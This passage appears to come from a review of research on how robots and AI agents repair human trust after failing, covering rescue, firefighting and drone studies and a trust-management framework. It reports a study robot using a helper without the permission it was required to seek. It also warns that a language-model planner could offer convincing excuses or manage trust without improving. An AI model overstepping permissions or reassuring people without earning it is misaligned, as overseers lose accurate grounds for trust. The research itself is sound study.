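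In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) tested a robot's promise to do better after it broke a rule. Thirty people each led a simulated rescue with two robots. One of them, RescueBot, had to ask the person before using the other as a helper. After about four minutes, it used the helper without asking, for a reason that served the rescue, and then promised to do better. For half the participants, RescueBot also gave up some authority. It recommended actions instead of announcing them as it had before, and it offered a button that barred it from using the helper.

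The table gives average trust at three points. The scales differ, so only the pattern along each row is comparable.

| Experiment | Before the failure | Just after it | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting game, "I'm busy" (scale 1 to 10) | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Firefighting game, reason given (scale 1 to 10) | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |
| House search, civilians, with and without apology (scale 1 to 6) | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
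| House search, soldiers, with and without apology (scale 1 to 6) | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| Simulated rescue, promise only (14-question survey) | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Simulated rescue, promise and less authority (14-question survey) | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

In the firefighting game, the explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, but it helped trust recover once the robot went back to work. Players who knew the reason regained about 98% of the trust they had lost, and the others regained about half. But these figures come from a single question asked during play. On the longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, trust fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and 5.8 points with it. Webb and colleagues stress that only the fall without the explanation was statistically significant, but the two falls are nearly the same size. The comparison message, "I'm busy",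 was also rather curt, and a robot that answered "Can't come yet" might have lost less trust.

The apology helped the civilians, whose trust rose by 0.80 points after it, compared with 0.34 points when the drone said nothing. Kox and colleagues could not detect an effect among the soldiers. In a debriefing, a few soldiers explained that people in the military say "I was wrong" but seldom "I am sorry", so a rescue service should probably have its own crews write the drone's apologies. The researchers analysed the two groups separately, though, and a significant effect in one group but not the other is weak evidence that the groups differ.

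Kox and colleagues also varied how the drone gave its advice. In one of the two searches, it stated how certain it was of each report, such as 70% certain that the floor was clear. Both groups trusted this version more overall, and the civilians lost less trust when it made its mistake. Perhaps the figures prepared them for it. A drone that reported 80%, 70% and 75% certainty, and was right exactly that often, would get all three floors right only 42% of the time, so a team that had heard those figures would have little reason to be shocked by one error.

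Kroon found no significant difference between the promise alone and the promise with reduced authority. Average trust kept falling in both groups, possibly for reasons that had little to do with repair. RescueBot's offence lowered trust by only about two points in one group, and one participant remarked that the robots had simply done as they were told. The software also slowed during the task, from a tenth of a second per step to more than a second, and people complained about sluggish robots. Of the 15 people who had the button, six never pressed it. In their written comments, several participants asked instead to know which rooms the robots had already searched.

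Robots' attempts to repair trust appear to help only a little. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert pooled 22 experiments on such attempts, with 3,763 participants. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that repair did better than no repair, and that apologies and explanations did best, but Esterwood called the effect so small that it is "not practically meaningful".

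Attempts to repair trust also become less effective as failures add up. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews research in which this happened with apologies, explanations and promises, and in which a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that had used a simpler repair. The drone therefore should not promise that there will be no more warm pipes, which it can't control, but it can safely promise to fly a second pass over every marker from now on. That is closer to compensation, which *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) found to be the most effective repair for a robot that kept letting people down. Denial is a poor choice because it made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did in *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025).

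In the firefighting game and the house search, trust partly recovered even when the agent did nothing to repair it. Players who had read only "I'm busy" regained half their lost trust after watching the robot work normally for the rest of the game. But this only happens if people keep using the agent long enough to see it succeed. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of participants were willing to let a robot try again after one failure, and 63% after two. A medic whom the agent has twice sent to a warm pipe may stop looking at the map.

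### Mistakes and choices

How well trust recovers also depends on whether the agent made an error or a decision. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), participants followed a partner through a simulated military mission until they ran into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and knowingly taken the faster, riskier route. Explaining the failure as an error restored participants' view of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining it as a decision restored only their view of its ability. The results were the same whether the partner was a virtual human or a robot.

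In the firefighting game, by contrast, players who learned the reason for the robot's choice rated its integrity higher at the end than at the start. The difference probably comes from what each agent chose. The firefighting robot left the player waiting so it could rescue someone from a burning building, while the other agent exposed its partner to danger to save time. Explaining a choice shows people the agent's priorities, which they may dislike.

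Suppose the planner at the collapsed building sends the medic up a damaged staircase because it is 90 seconds quicker, and a step gives way. If the planner explains that it weighed the risk and accepted it, the medic learns that it will accept such risks for her again. Her trust should fall, and the commander needs to change the rule the planner is following, because a better-worded message would not help.

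### Good enough trust

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, think that research concentrates too much on repairing trust. They propose trust satisficing, or keeping trust at a level good enough for the task at hand. The level needed can change even if nobody fails. A medic may trust a rover enough to let it map an empty corridor but not enough to let it move a casualty.

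Their framework starts before the mission. Team members fill in a short survey about how much they trust the robot, then receive training in how it makes decisions and where it is likely to fail. Finally, the team agrees on a "concept of operations", a written plan that specifies who is responsible for what, how much the robot may do alone, and what should trigger a change in that.

During the mission, the system repeatedly estimates how much people trust the robot and compares this with the trust the current task requires. It can base these estimates on behaviour, such as how often people override the robot or how quickly they act on its reports, and on physical signals such as heart rate or eye movements. Each robot would keep two running estimates, of how much its teammates trust it and how far it can trust them. If trust falls short, the robot or a person acts to repair or build it. If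 people trust the robot more than its abilities justify, the right response is to lower that trust, which Webb and Hunt call dampening, for example by warning people that the next task may be too hard for the robot. After the mission, the team reviews the records and asks what would have happened if it had acted differently.

An instant team can do only part of this. Webb and Hunt expect the survey to work when members know in advance which robot they will use, but a team that forms on the pavement won't know this. They also think such a team is unlikely to wear body sensors, and they accept that it will have very little time to draw up a plan. They suggest that emergency services could agree on a standard plan beforehand, as they do with whistle signals. The review of the records can wait for days, as long as somebody keeps the data.

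Estimating trust from behaviour looks feasible at short notice, but a system that has just started working with the medic has no record of how she normally works. If she overrides the drone twice, she may distrust it, or she may have seen something that it missed.

Lowering the amount of trust a task requires is probably the most useful option the framework offers an instant team. It relies on variable autonomy, in which control shifts between person and agent according to the situation. For example, Webb and Hunt say the plan should give a person more control when an unreliable drone is flying near civilians. A slow rover mapping an empty building could carry on alone. They also want robots to hand over decisions that involve moral judgement, such as whether to keep watching a building or help a civilian get out of it.

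At the collapsed building, suppose the medic's trust in the drone drops from 4.5 to 3.5 on the seven-point scale used earlier, and she needs a trust level of 4 to crawl into a gap based on a marker alone. The drone could try to win back half a point. Or the commander could check the thermal image behind each marker before the medic goes in, which might lower the trust she needs to 3. She could then continue immediately, even though her trust in the drone is still 3.5.

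If each image takes the commander 15 seconds, he needs five minutes to check twenty markers. The medic also now depends on his reading of thermal images, and if he has never seen one before, he may be worse at it than the drone. Giving a person control moves some of the trust onto that person, who in an instant team is another stranger. A handover during a failure is riskier still, because the person takes over when things are already going wrong, like the pilots who suddenly had to fly an aircraft covered in ice.

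### How much of the framework anyone has tested

Webb and Hunt present an outline, and nobody has yet run the whole loop with a real team, though the experiments above bear on parts of it. The firefighting game supports the use of explanations, at least on the single-question measure. Webb and Hunt point to the movements recorded in Bristol as a way to measure trust without asking people.

In that analysis, Webb and colleagues compared how closely a participant's walking speed and a rover's speed varied together when the two were within two metres of each other. Among people who had experienced the outage, those whose movements became less coordinated with the blue rover's tended to report a bigger loss of trust (a correlation of −0.65). In principle, a robot could detect this change and respond before the person complains.

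That conclusion rests on only ten people. The researchers ran the same test for two rovers in two groups, and only one of the four results was significant. If there were no real connection, at least one of four independent tests would still come out significant about 19% of the time. Webb and colleagues also mention that people may have needed time to readjust after three minutes without the rovers.

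Kroon's thesis comes closest to testing variable autonomy as a response to failure, and it found no gain in trust. But if Webb and Hunt are right, the point of giving a person more control is to let the team work safely while trust is low, so a gain in trust is the wrong thing to look for. A better test would measure how many victims each team rescued after the failure and how many of the robot's mistakes the person caught. Giving people more control may also increase their workload. Participants in Kroon's reduced-authority group reported slightly more workload, though the difference was not significant.

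### When trust should stay down

In experiments on repair, researchers mostly count a rise in trust as success, whether or not the agent deserves it. In the house search, the researchers last measured trust just after the drone reported on the third floor, before anybody knew whether that report was right. Trust had risen, most of all among civilians who had received an apology, though the drone had done nothing to show that its faulty sensor was working again. Kox and colleagues warn that such trust can be misplaced and lead people to rely on an agent when they shouldn't.

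*Trust in Human Robot Interaction* raises the same worry. It describes an experiment in which 326 people judged a guide robot that had made a mistake. They considered the robot more capable when it identified its mistake and said how it would put things right. But they liked it better when it simply apologised, and only the simple apology made them more willing to use it. This might be harmless on a museum tour, but in a search, a medic could go back into a gap only because the agent had apologised.

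By the arithmetic at the start, an apology should not change the medic's estimate of the drone, since a poor drone can apologise as well as a good one. An explanation of where the mistakes occur can change it. If the drone reports that it confuses people with heating pipes near the boiler room, she can distrust its markers there and keep using the rest. She could also test the claim by checking whether the warm pipe was near the boiler room.

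Many explanations are impossible to check in time. The player in the firefighting game could not see the person the robot was helping, so the same explanation would probably have restored trust just as well if nobody had been there. The robot deserved the trust it regained because its explanation was true, but a planner that runs on a language model could produce an equally convincing excuse for a bad decision without any intention to deceive. Designers who build an agent to estimate how much people trust it and act when the estimate drops need to make sure that it gets better at its job, and not only at reassuring people. Webb and Hunt partly guard against this by including dampening alongside repair, but nobody in an instant team has enough evidence to say which of the two the drone needs.

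Too little trust also causes problems. A good drone will sometimes make an early mistake, and if the team grounds it, the medic has to search for casualties room by room. But she can trust the drone less and still use it. After the warm pipe, she should expect about 74% of its markers to be right, down from about 83%. Following them is still far better than opening doors at random, so she can keep doing it. Before she crawls under anything unstable, she can knock on the slab and wait for somebody to answer.
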